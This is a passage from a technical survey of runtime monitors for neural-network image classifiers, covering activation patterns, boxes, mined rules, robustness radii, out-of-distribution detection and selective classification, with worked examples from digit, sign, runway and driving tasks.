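The network misclassified 1.19% of the handwritten digits in the validation set. The table gives the monitor's results for three values of γ. The last two columns can be calculated from the others and this error rate.

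| γ | Images rejected | Rejected images that were errors | Share of all errors caught | Error rate among passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 0.40% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 0.77% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 1.01% |

The monitor's rejections help predict errors. With γ = 2, the network was about 27 times as likely to be wrong on a rejected image as on an average one. Cheng and colleagues highlight this setting because the monitor accepts 99.4% of images, but it also misses five out of six errors.

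They also built a monitor for stop signs. With γ = 3, it rejected 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those. The network's overall error rate of 3.27% is for all 43 kinds of sign, so it can't serve as a baseline for the stop-sign monitor.

When the monitor rejects an image, no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a string that differs from the new image's string in γ or fewer places. Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine, which is true only in this narrow sense. The network may still have classified the image correctly, as it did for more than two thirds of the digits that the monitor rejected with γ = 2.

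On-off strings discard how strongly each neuron responds. The monitor that Henzinger and colleagues built keeps the lowest and highest value of each neuron among the correctly classified training images of a class. These limits form a box with one side per neuron. Their worked example has a layer of two neurons and two classes, here called A and B:

- Training images of class A gave (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second.
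- Training images of class B gave (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39.

Suppose the network labels a new image B. If its activations are (0.03, 0.35), both values are within the limits for B and the image passes. If they are (0.10, 0.35), the first value is too high and the image fails. Activations of (0.40, 0.48) also fail, because they are within the limits for A but the network labeled the image B.

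An image labelled A with activations of (0.31, 0.51) also passes, although the only training image with a first value that low had a second value of 0.45, at the opposite edge of the box. Boxes can contain a lot of empty space like this, and one unusual training image can stretch a side. Henzinger and colleagues reduce the problem by sorting each class's training images into clusters and drawing a box around each cluster. They also tried octagons, which cut off the corners. On the digits, plain boxes on four layers caught more and raised fewer false warnings than octagons on one layer, and took 2 seconds compared with 121 for the octagons.

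The check's main advantage is speed. It makes two comparisons per neuron for each box and took less than a millisecond per image in all their benchmarks.

To validate the monitor, the team trained each network on some of the classes in a dataset and tested it on all of them. The network always misclassifies an image from a missing class because it has no correct label to give. With five of the ten digits left out of training, this accounted for errors on about half of the 10,000 test images, while a network with 99% accuracy on the other half would add only about 50 more. The experiment therefore tested almost entirely whether the monitor could recognise new kinds of object, and a monitor could do very well on it while missing every error on the classes the network was trained on.

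### Rules mined from neuron values

Patterns and boxes describe what is normal. Another approach is to learn directly which activations go with right and wrong answers. It grew out of *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019), which looked for rules of the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network gives this output".

Their smallest example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. The first hidden neuron is on when x₁ − x₂ is positive, and the second is off when x₁ + x₂ is zero or negative. If both conditions hold, the rest of the network computes scores of 0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 1 and −0.5(x₁ − x₂) for class 2. Since x₁ − x₂ is positive, class 1 always scores higher, so the network provably predicts class 1 whenever the first neuron is on and the second is off.

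In larger networks, a tool called Prophecy finds candidate rules from data. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the procedure for a run-time monitor:

1. Run the network on labelled images, record the neuron values at a chosen layer, and mark each answer as correct or incorrect.
2. Fit a decision tree. The algorithm looks for the neuron and the threshold that best separate correct answers from incorrect ones, splits the images there, and repeats the search within each group.
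3. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, such as "neuron 2 is at most 5.02 and neuron 4 is above 0.7". Keep only the paths that end in a group where every answer was correct or every answer was incorrect.
4. Do the same at other layers.
5. At run time, count the rules that a new image satisfies. The monitor outputs "correct" if more rules for correct answers apply, "incorrect" if more rules for incorrect answers apply, and "uncertain" if there is a tie.

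Păsăreanu and colleagues use mined rules to guard their taxiing aircraft.

A program called Marabou can prove some of these rules. For one rule about handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove that the network answers "5" for every input within certain limits around the training images that satisfy the rule. This doesn't prove that the image shows a 5. To prove that answers are correct, the solver would need the right answer for every possible input, and Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge in a related example that those answers aren't available. The evidence for a rule about correct answers therefore comes from tests on labelled images.

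Prophecy keeps only rules that make no mistakes on its training images. On new digits, the rule for "5" was still right every time and covered 78% of the cases it was meant to cover. A rule for misclassified digits was right for 80% of the new images that satisfied it and found 30% of the errors.

The tool's limits are clearer in an experiment with CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions. Gopinath and colleagues used it to tell cars from trucks, and recorded 263,168 neuron values for each of 400 images it classified correctly and 97 it misclassified. On held-out images, the best rule for correct answers was right 67% of the time, and the best rule for incorrect answers was right 36% of the time.

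Their precision and recall figures imply that the held-out set contained 100 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones. An answer picked at random from that set would be correct 67% of the time and incorrect 33% of the time, so the rules did about as well as chance. This isn't surprising, because with 348 training images and hundreds of thousands of neuron values, some neurons will separate the training images by luck. Gopinath and colleagues say the rules show potential. The experiment shows that the tool can process a model of this size, but it provides no real evidence that the rules can predict the model's errors.

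### Disagreement between layers

A network builds its answer layer by layer, and the intermediate layers sometimes point to a different answer from the final one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) assumed in *DISSECTOR* that a network's confidence should increase from layer to layer when it can handle an image, and that an image beyond its abilities would produce confused intermediate predictions.

Their tool separated the two kinds of image with an average area under the curve of 0.89 and added 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds of computation. It also raised the accuracy of models in use by up to 20% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If that means percentage points, the tool must have rejected at least a fifth of the images to reach the largest gain, because the gain can't exceed the share of images rejected.

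Xiao and colleagues' tool, SelfChecker, works similarly. For each layer and class, it estimates how densely the class's training images fill each region of the activation space by placing a small bell curve on each image and adding up the curves. At each layer, it then assigns a new image to the class whose training images are densest around the new image's activations. SelfChecker raises an alarm if most of the layers it consults disagree with the network's final answer.

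In one example, a network labelled a handwritten 6 as a 1. Its three convolutional layers indicated 1, 6 and 6, so a majority vote would reject the label and could suggest the correct one. For a 3 that the network labelled correctly, the layers indicated 3, 3 and 2, so the vote would accept the label. Some layers are unreliable for some classes, so the tool uses a validation set to find the best combination of layers for each class.

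Across four image datasets and three network designs, Xiao and colleagues report that their check raised alarms on 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of correct ones. If a network were wrong on 100 images out of 1,000, the check would catch about 61 errors and withhold about 18 correct outputs. These are strong results, and unlike the box experiments, they concern ordinary mistakes. They depend on the assumption that images in use resemble the training and validation images. The check took about 35 milliseconds, about a third of the time between frames for a camera running at ten frames per second.

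### Stability under small changes

A network's answer may also be fragile, in the sense that a tiny change to the image would flip it. The robustness radius measures this:

R(f, x) is the largest η such that f(y) = f(x) for every image y in which no pixel differs from x by more than η.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, a radius of 0.01 means that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1% of the range from black to white. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) proposed rejecting images with a small radius. Testing random changes can't establish the radius, because the sample might miss a change that alters the answer. They instead used a verifier, a program that reasons about all the changes within a given radius at once, and searched for the largest radius at which the answer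 stays the same by repeatedly halving the search interval.

Correct answers had larger radii on average than incorrect ones in all 34 trained networks, three of which are shown in the table. The averages cover only ten images of each kind.

| Network | Accuracy | Average radius, correct | Average radius, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small fully connected | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 |
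| Digits, convolutional | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 |

In a larger sample from the convolutional digit network, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75 of 100 misclassified images and 3 of 100 correctly classified ones. On 10,000 ordinary images, this network would make about 138 errors. The check would catch about 104 of them and withhold about 296 correct answers, so the error rate would fall from 1.38% for all images to about 0.36% for those that pass. Catching all 100 errors in the sample required a threshold of 0.016, which also rejected 24% of the correctly classified images.

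Computation time was the main obstacle. An exact verifier took 11 seconds to test a single value of η on a network with only about 100 neurons, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Liu and colleagues therefore used a faster verifier that guarantees only a lower bound on the true radius. On the small network, this bound was between 44% and 100% of the exact radius, except for images where the verifier could guarantee nothing. They could not measure how close the bound was on the convolutional networks, because the exact calculation had not finished after several days.

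The faster verifier took about 0.2 seconds per test on the convolutional digit network and 1.7 to 2.4 seconds on the CIFAR-10 networks. A fixed threshold needs only one test per image, but even 0.2 seconds is twice the interval between frames at ten frames per second. Verifiers at the time also couldn't handle the types of layers used in the most accurate CIFAR-10 networks.

Liu and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images with a standard attack that slightly changes every pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. With the larger of the two step sizes they tried, the altered images in the table that fooled the network had the same average radius as the images it classified correctly, 0.0017. In a second network, the images that fooled it had a larger average radius than those it classified correctly, 0.0029 against 0.0025. A radius check would therefore have treated these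 wrong answers as at least as reliable as the right ones.

### Why a familiar or stable response can be wrong

The robustness radius does not depend on the correct answer. A pedestrian detector that always answers "no pedestrian" has an unlimited radius for every image, but it is wrong whenever someone is in the road. Real detectors are more accurate, but one that never detects a person behind an umbrella may give the same wrong answer on all nearby images, which would give it a large radius.

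Familiar activations have a related problem, because a network discards information from layer to layer. If images of a distant pedestrian and a signpost produce the same activations at some layer, the network gives both the same output, since everything after that layer depends only on those activations. The output is therefore wrong for at least one of them. A check that reads only that layer or later ones also treats both images alike. If the network is right about one image, the check must either release the wrong output or withhold the right one. Exact matches are rare, but a check that uses a box or a Hamming distance also treats near matches as equal. Earlier layers may still separate the two images, which is a good reason to compare layers.

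A network can also learn the wrong cue. Suppose every runway in the training images has grass along its edges, and the network learns to find the runway's corners from the boundary between pavement and grass. On a runway with paved shoulders, it may place the corners at the outer edge of the shoulders. The image contains pavement, grass and a sharp boundary between them, so the activations look ordinary and changing a few pixels doesn't change the answer.

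### A runway monitor from 2026

EASA's guidance calls for monitoring a system's internal representation of the situation as well as its inputs and outputs. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, tried to examine which cues a network relies on. Their network, a vision transformer, locates the four corners of a runway in a picture taken during the approach. It divides the picture into 256 square patches and computes a list of 384 numbers for each.

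Single numbers in such a list rarely have a clear meaning, so the team used sparse coding. An algorithm learned 512 directions, called atoms, such that a weighted sum of at most eight atoms approximates any patch's list. These sums accounted for more than 90% of the variation. The most active patches for some atoms showed threshold markings or tarmac edges, while those for others showed the textures of a particular simulator.

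The training pictures came from two simulators and two satellite image services. The team called an atom "contentful" if it was active about equally often in all four sources, and "stylistic" if its activity varied more than that of the median atom. The part of the network that computes the corner positions placed 82% of its weight on contentful atoms. A second network, which started without pretrained features and made larger errors, placed 80% on them. Valentin and colleagues note that this measure therefore couldn't explain why the first network was more accurate.

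For the run-time check, they average the patches using the same weights that the network uses to locate the corners, and express the result in atoms. A logistic classifier then computes

p = σ(b + Σⱼ βⱼ aⱼ),

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 otherwise, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number t to a value between 0 and 1. The bias b cannot be positive and the weights βⱼ cannot be negative, so the check assumes that an image is unsuitable until enough useful atoms are active. With b = −3 and three atoms of weight 2, for instance, p is 0.27 if one atom is active, 0.73 if two are and 0.95 if all three are. A penalty on the size of the weights sets most of them to zero. In the version that Valentin and colleagues highlight, about 34 of the 512 atoms remained, and 78% of those were contentful.

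This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96. The positive cases were crops that contained the runway, and the negative cases were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. The AUROC therefore measures how well the check detects a runway in the picture, not whether the corner positions are accurate.

The difference is large for this task. Valentin and colleagues write that errors of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. On the test crops that contained a runway, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels and its mean error 4.4, so about half of these crops had errors near or above two pixels. The AUROC calculation counted every crop with a runway as suitable, whatever the network's error, so a check that passed all of them and rejected every crop without a runway would have scored a perfect 1.

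Valentin and colleagues call their method "out-of-model-scope" detection, but they define the scope by whether the features the network relies on are present, whereas Guérin and colleagues define it by whether the output is correct. The new check could help catch failures of the earlier component that is meant to find the runway and crop the image around it, and it can show an engineer which expected features were missing. To test whether it also predicts accurate positions, one would have to recompute the AUROC using only crops that contain a runway, separating those with errors above two pixels from the rest.

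## When theory says a passed check implies a correct output

The usual argument that a passed check implies a correct output requires that the check's score measure how familiar an image is and that the network be right on familiar images. The argument fails if either condition is false, but a check can still predict errors without measuring familiarity.

### Whether the scores measure familiarity

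*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common scores measure something other than whether an image came from a different distribution. A distance check measures how unusual the network's features are, and a confidence check measures how strongly the network favors one known label over the others. Training a network to tell known classes apart does not encourage features that would reveal a different distribution.

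To demonstrate the problem, they trained a classifier to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Features that separate cats from vehicles don't need to separate cats from dogs, and the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network has no correct label for a dog, so a check based on this distance would let through many wrong outputs.

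A better distance formula could fix only part of this. Li and colleagues estimated the limit for any such formula by training a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real check would never have the unfamiliar ones. For a large vision model pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar images was still below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary distance checks did worse because they also count features that don't help separate the two groups. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised their AUROC by more than 0.1 on average, but choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. Directions that suited one kind of unfamiliar image also made detection of other kinds worse.

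Confidence-type checks had a similar problem. At thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, they accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models. Li and colleagues also tested how well confidence could separate unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones that contain several objects and so have several defensible labels. The AUROC was only about 0.6, because the networks had low confidence on both groups.

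That last result is a flaw in a detector of unfamiliar images, but not necessarily in a gate. If the network is often wrong on photographs with several objects, low confidence is a good reason to withhold its output, even when the photograph is familiar. Li and colleagues' argument therefore weakens the step through familiarity more than it weakens confidence as a direct predictor of errors, though the dogs are a problem for both.

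Showing the network unfamiliar images during training helps it detect later ones if they are similar. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, it also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes, which the network should ideally have handled. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang (2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in several general settings, and gives conditions under which one can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative results to some cases where familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

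### Why unfamiliar images can look more likely

A generative model seems to offer a more direct measure of familiarity. It learns a probability density over whole images, so an engineer could reject any image with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018) tested this idea with Glow, which can calculate an image's density exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then used it to score SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

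They report the scores in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image. New images from CIFAR-10, the dataset the model had trained on, averaged 3.464, and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. This means the model gave the house numbers a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times as high as the new CIFAR-10 images, using geometric averages. Images of a single colour scored even lower, at 0.589. Two other types of generative model also rated the house numbers more likely, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference.

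A simplified example shows how this can happen even if the model is perfect. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a training image independently follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log density of an image is then minus half the sum of its squared values. For training images, this quantity averages −1,536, with a standard deviation of about 39. For unfamiliar images with the same mean but a variance of 0.8, it averages −1,229, almost eight standard deviations higher, so a check that rejects low densities would pass practically all of them.

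Nalisnick and colleagues found the same relationship in real images. The house-number images in SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but a smaller variance, so in the researchers' words SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. When they made images greyer, which reduced the variance, the likelihood rose.

A more general account uses entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on this decomposition from earlier work:

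average log density of familiar images − average log density of unfamiliar images = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

Here P is the distribution of familiar images, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones, M the model and H the entropy. KL measures how badly the model fits each distribution. In the Gaussian example, KL(P‖M) is zero because the model is perfect. For each pixel value, KL(Q‖M) adds 0.012 in favour of the familiar images, but the entropy difference subtracts 0.112. The total is −0.1, so the model gives the unfamiliar images a higher log-likelihood on average, and further training could not change that.

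Kim and Yoon tried to restore the expected order by adding noise to each image before scoring it, with more noise for images that resembled the training set less. This worked, but it worked about as well when they gave the model only the noise, without the image. The density evidently depended on the amount of randomness, while the information about familiarity came from the separate measure of resemblance that set the noise level.

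Another explanation is that familiar images do not lie where the density is highest. In the Gaussian example, the most likely image has every value at 0, but the squared values of real training images almost always add up to roughly 3,072. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore test whether an image's likelihood is typical of familiar images, which means it can be too high as well as too low. Their test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, show that a region with very high density can hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. *Resultant* (2024) reviews these and other explanations and describes the fundamental reasons as unresolved.

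Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) prove in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible detector of unfamiliar images if those images are spread evenly over all possible inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is unfamiliar are proportional to p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar). An even spread makes the numerator constant, so the odds depend only on p(x | familiar), the likelihood. However, images spread evenly over all possible pixel values look like television static. The unfamiliar images that a car meets show fog, odd vehicles and strange road layouts, and a density learned from familiar images contains no information about how common those are.

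### Whether familiar images get correct outputs

Suppose that a check could measure familiarity perfectly. The best argument that the network would then be right relies on smoothness. Let x be a new image and z a training image within a small distance r of it. As before, f is the network's output and Ω the correct answer. If

- the network is right on the training image, so f(z) = Ω(z),
- the correct answer does not change within distance r, so Ω(x) = Ω(z), and
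- the network's output does not change within distance r, so f(x) = f(z),

then f(x) = f(z) = Ω(z) = Ω(x), and the output is correct. The logic is sound, so the argument depends on whether the premises hold for real images.

Correct labels do change slowly as an image's pixels change. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, every test image was at least 0.220 away from every training image of a different class. Attacks meant to fool a network typically change each pixel by at most 0.031.

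Those attacks often succeed, so the premise about the network fails for ordinary networks. In the cases described earlier, the radii Liu and colleagues could guarantee for correctly classified CIFAR-10 images averaged about a hundredth of the distance between classes, although the true radii may be larger.

Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and stable classifier exists whenever the classes are this well separated, but finding it from data is harder. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct problems where one very faint feature is enough to determine the label. An algorithm can easily learn an accurate classifier that uses this feature, but a small disturbance can erase the feature. A stable classifier has to use the other features, and the data needed to learn how they determine the label grows exponentially with the number of features.

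The argument also works only if there is a training image close to x. Prach and Lampert prove that, if a stable classifier exists, 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training images are enough for nearly every new image to have one within distance δ, where d is the number of pixel values. With δ = 0.1 and only ten pixel values, that is 370 billion images. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is 37 followed by 3,072 zeros.

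Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so far fewer examples may be enough in practice. But moving a sharp black-and-white edge sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values by 1, the full range, so two photographs that look identical to a person can be as far apart by this measure as any two images.

Measuring distance between the network's features instead makes close neighbours easier to find, and the last layer's scores usually change gradually with those features. The premises about neighbours and the network are then more likely to hold. But the premise about labels can fail, because the correct answer can change abruptly between images with almost the same features, as it did with the cats and dogs.

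Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, turned the idea of nearby training images into a score:

trust score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one ÷ distance to the predicted class.

"To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier" scores an output by dividing the input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. If the network answers "cat" for an image that lies 2 units from the nearest training cats and 6 units from the nearest other class, the score is 3. The paper proves that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a high score means the network agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable label for an image.

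The amount of data needed is again a problem. One part of the error in their estimate shrinks as n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training images and D is the number of dimensions the data actually occupies. Halving that part takes 4^D times as many images, or about a million times as many if D is 10. In their experiments, the trust score beat the network's own confidence on data with few dimensions but gave little or no improvement on image datasets. They call the result on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, essentially negative.

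### Errors on familiar images

A network that agrees with the best possible classifier can still be wrong. Suppose that 10% of a car's images show a distant upright shape that is a pedestrian 60% of the time and a signpost 40% of the time, and that nothing in the image reveals which. The best answer for these images is "pedestrian", so a network that gives that answer and is right on everything else is still wrong on 4% of all images.

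If the training set contains thousands of these shapes, a familiarity check passes them all and the error rate stays at 4%. A confidence check could do better. If the network gives these images a confidence of 0.6 and everything else more than 0.9, a threshold of 0.7 removes every error but also withholds correct answers for 6% of images. No check that uses only the image can remove all the errors without withholding these correct answers, but one that also uses a second sensor might.

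Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call this source of error Bayes noise. They divide the gap between a real check and a perfect one into several parts, including limits on what the network can represent, mistakes in how the score ranks images, too little data, and changes in the distribution. A network that is too simple for its task will make errors on familiar, clear images, and a familiarity check will pass those images too. Guérin and colleagues test how much this matters in benchmark experiments with a perfect detector of unfamiliar images. Rabanser and Papernot also find that rescaling confidence, so that a score of 0.8 means the network is right 80% of the time, does little to improve a check, since it rarely changes how the images rank.

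### What labelled images can guarantee

Selective classification, the theory of classifiers that may decline to answer, avoids both links by counting errors directly. It dates back to Chow's work in 1957. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed in 2010 that, with noise-free data and a correct classifier among the candidates, a learner can approach the ideal trade-off between errors and rejections as its data grows. Real networks rarely meet those conditions. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method that works with any trained network and any score. It uses a separate set of labelled images to choose a threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

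Their guarantee uses the binomial distribution. If the network makes k errors on m accepted images, the upper limit b on the true error rate is the solution of

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from m, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate were b.

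Suppose a fixed check accepts 1,000 labelled images and the network is right on all of them. With k = 0, the equation becomes (1 − b)^1000 = δ. Setting δ to 0.05 gives b = 0.0030, so the engineer can state with 95% confidence that the error rate among accepted images is at most 0.30%. A single error would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

If the engineer used the same images to search for the threshold, the limit has to be higher, because one of the thresholds tried might have looked good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method divides δ by the number of steps in the search. With ten steps, δ becomes 0.005 and the limit rises to 0.53%. Even with a fixed check, the engineer would need about three million accepted images without an error to support a limit of one in a million with 95% confidence.

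The method worked well on CIFAR-10. The network was right on 93.54% of images overall. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 labelled images to choose thresholds, allowed a 0.1% chance of failure, and tested them on about 5,000 others.

| Error rate requested | Error rate on test images | Share of test images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

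The score here was ordinary softmax confidence, and the guarantee would hold even for a useless score. But with random scores, the error rate among accepted images would stay near 6.5% at every threshold, so the method could not reach the requested 1%.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled images and the images met in operation are independent draws from the same distribution. Frames from a video are not independent. At ten frames per second, 1,000 consecutive frames cover 100 seconds of driving, perhaps on one road in one kind of light, so they provide much weaker evidence than 1,000 separate scenes.

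The limit also applies only to the average error rate over all accepted images. If only 20 of the 1,000 accepted images were taken at night, finding no errors among those 20 supports an upper limit of 13.9% on the error rate for night images. An operator who switches the system to night use can't rely on the 0.30% limit.

### Accuracy in new conditions without labels

In new conditions, images are usually plentiful but unlabelled. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan et al., 2022) proves that these images are not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the new images, we can determine the accuracy only if further assumptions fix the probability of each label given each image.

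For example, suppose a network uses images from an aircraft's camera to estimate the distance from the centre line of a taxiway, and somebody knocks the camera so that it points slightly to one side. Each new image could have come from an undamaged aircraft in a slightly different position, so all the images may resemble those in the training data. But the correct distance for a given image has changed, and no check that uses only the images is guaranteed to detect this.

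An assumption about what changed can restore the missing information, but different assumptions give different answers. For example, an invented pedestrian detector answers "pedestrian" whenever it detects a human shape. Half of its training images contain a pedestrian. It detects a shape in 60% of those and, because of shadows and posts, in 10% of the others. It is therefore right on 75% of the training images and detects no shape in 65% of them.

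In operation, the share of images without a shape rises to 80%. This might be because pedestrians have become rarer. If they look the same as before (an assumption called label shift), they must now appear in 20% of images, and the detector's accuracy has risen to 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 84%. Alternatively, images with and without a shape might each be as likely to contain a pedestrian as they were in training (covariate shift). Pedestrians then appear in 42% of images but are harder to see, and accuracy has fallen to 73%. The same unlabelled images are consistent with both conclusions.

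Covariate shift is often a reasonable assumption for vision, since fog doesn't change what a pedestrian is. To calculate accuracy after such a shift, an engineer gives more weight to labelled training images of the kinds that have become more common. This only works if the training set contains every kind of image that now occurs, so an engineer can't use it to calculate accuracy in fog if no training images show fog.

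For some simple classifiers, a test on unlabelled data can prove that the error is low. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) studies algorithms that accept or reject a whole batch of new inputs. If the algorithm accepts, the classifier's error on the new distribution is small with high probability. The algorithm must also usually accept when the distribution has not changed.

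One of their methods is easy to picture in two dimensions, when a straight line through the origin separates two classes. The training data narrow the line's angle to a small range, and all the lines in that range classify inputs the same way except in a thin wedge. If few new inputs fall in the wedge, the learned line and the true line agree on nearly all of them, no matter where the rest lie.

This comes close to what designers hope an input validity check will do. But it assumes that the same line gives the correct labels in both training and operation, and nobody can verify that kind of assumption for street scenes. The computation can also take impractically long. Klivans and colleagues prove that for convex shapes in d dimensions, the running time must grow exponentially with d. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to broader classes of functions,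 but its guarantee, like the earlier one, applies to a distribution of inputs rather than to a single camera image.

### How a check can predict conditions but not errors

Garg and colleagues also propose a way to estimate a network's accuracy on new images. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled validation images below it equals the network's error rate on those images. If the network is wrong on 5% of validation images, 5% fall below the threshold. If 30% of the images from a foggy day fall below it, they estimate that the network is wrong on 30% of that day's images. Across a range of datasets, this estimate was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. However, it can be exactly right for the foggy day without identifying which outputs are wrong, because the images below the threshold may not be the ones the network gets wrong.

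The same can happen with a check. The gain from a check over random rejection at the same rate is

G = P(fails and wrong) − P(fails) × P(wrong),

where "fails" means that the image fails the check and "wrong" means that the network's output is wrong. Suppose the images come from several conditions. Condition k supplies a share w_k of the images, a share r_k of its images fail the check, and the network is wrong on a share e_k of them. With r and e as the overall rates, the gain splits exactly into two sums:

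G = Σ_k w_k [P(fails and wrong | k) − r_k e_k] + Σ_k w_k (r_k − r)(e_k − e).

The sum with the square brackets measures within-condition prediction. It is zero if the check rejects right and wrong outputs equally often in each condition. The other sum measures between-condition prediction and is positive if the check rejects more images in the conditions where the network does worse. With two conditions, this other sum simplifies to w₁w₂(r₂ − r₁)(e₂ − e₁).

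In a hypothetical test, the network gets 30 of 600 clear images and 160 of 400 foggy images wrong. A check rejects 10% of the clear images and 80% of the foggy ones, chosen at random within each group.

| | Images | Images that pass | Error rate before the check | Error rate among passes | Error rate among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 540 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Fog | 400 | 80 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
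| Together | 1,000 | 620 | 19% | 9.5% | 34.5% |

On the combined set, the check halves the error rate. Its gain over random rejection is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.059, and its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.69. But within each condition, the gain is zero and the AUROC is 0.5. Experiments with runway images show a similar pattern.

The combined figures also depend on the weather during the test. If fog made up 80% of the images instead of 40%, the same network and check would give an error rate of 21% among images that passed the check.

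Whether such a check is useful depends on what the system does when an input fails. A car that slows down for several minutes after repeated failures would mostly slow down in fog, as its designers want. A system that takes new images until one passes would gain nothing. In fog, the output it accepted would still be wrong 40% of the time, and it would need five attempts on average to get one if the attempts were independent.

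Evaluators can look for this problem by calculating the AUROC separately for each condition, but the result depends on how finely they divide the conditions. For example, a check that seems to find individual errors in fog may only be separating thick fog from thin fog.

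## Benchmark experiments with image classifiers

Image classifiers make it easiest to measure how often a network gets familiar images wrong and unfamiliar ones right. Public datasets hold tens of thousands of labelled images, and a researcher can get unfamiliar images by altering familiar ones or borrowing them from another dataset. Guérin and colleagues used image classifiers to test whether a good detector of unfamiliar images also detects errors well.

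The experiments used three datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the SVHN house numbers. Each dataset was paired with nine sets of images that researchers would normally call out-of-distribution (OOD). Three sets contained classes the network had never learned, three contained ordinary test images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated, and three contained adversarial images made with standard attacks. Testing two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios, each of which mixed ordinary test images with one OOD set.

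### A perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Guérin and colleagues knew which images came from the OOD sets, so they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejects all of those images and accepts all the others. They scored it on how well it rejected the network's errors, using recall (the share of errors it rejected) and precision (the share of rejected outputs that were wrong).

In the median scenario with unknown classes, recall was below 0.93, so more than 7% of the errors went undetected. Recall was even lower for altered and adversarial images. Precision also dropped for these images because the network classified many of them correctly.

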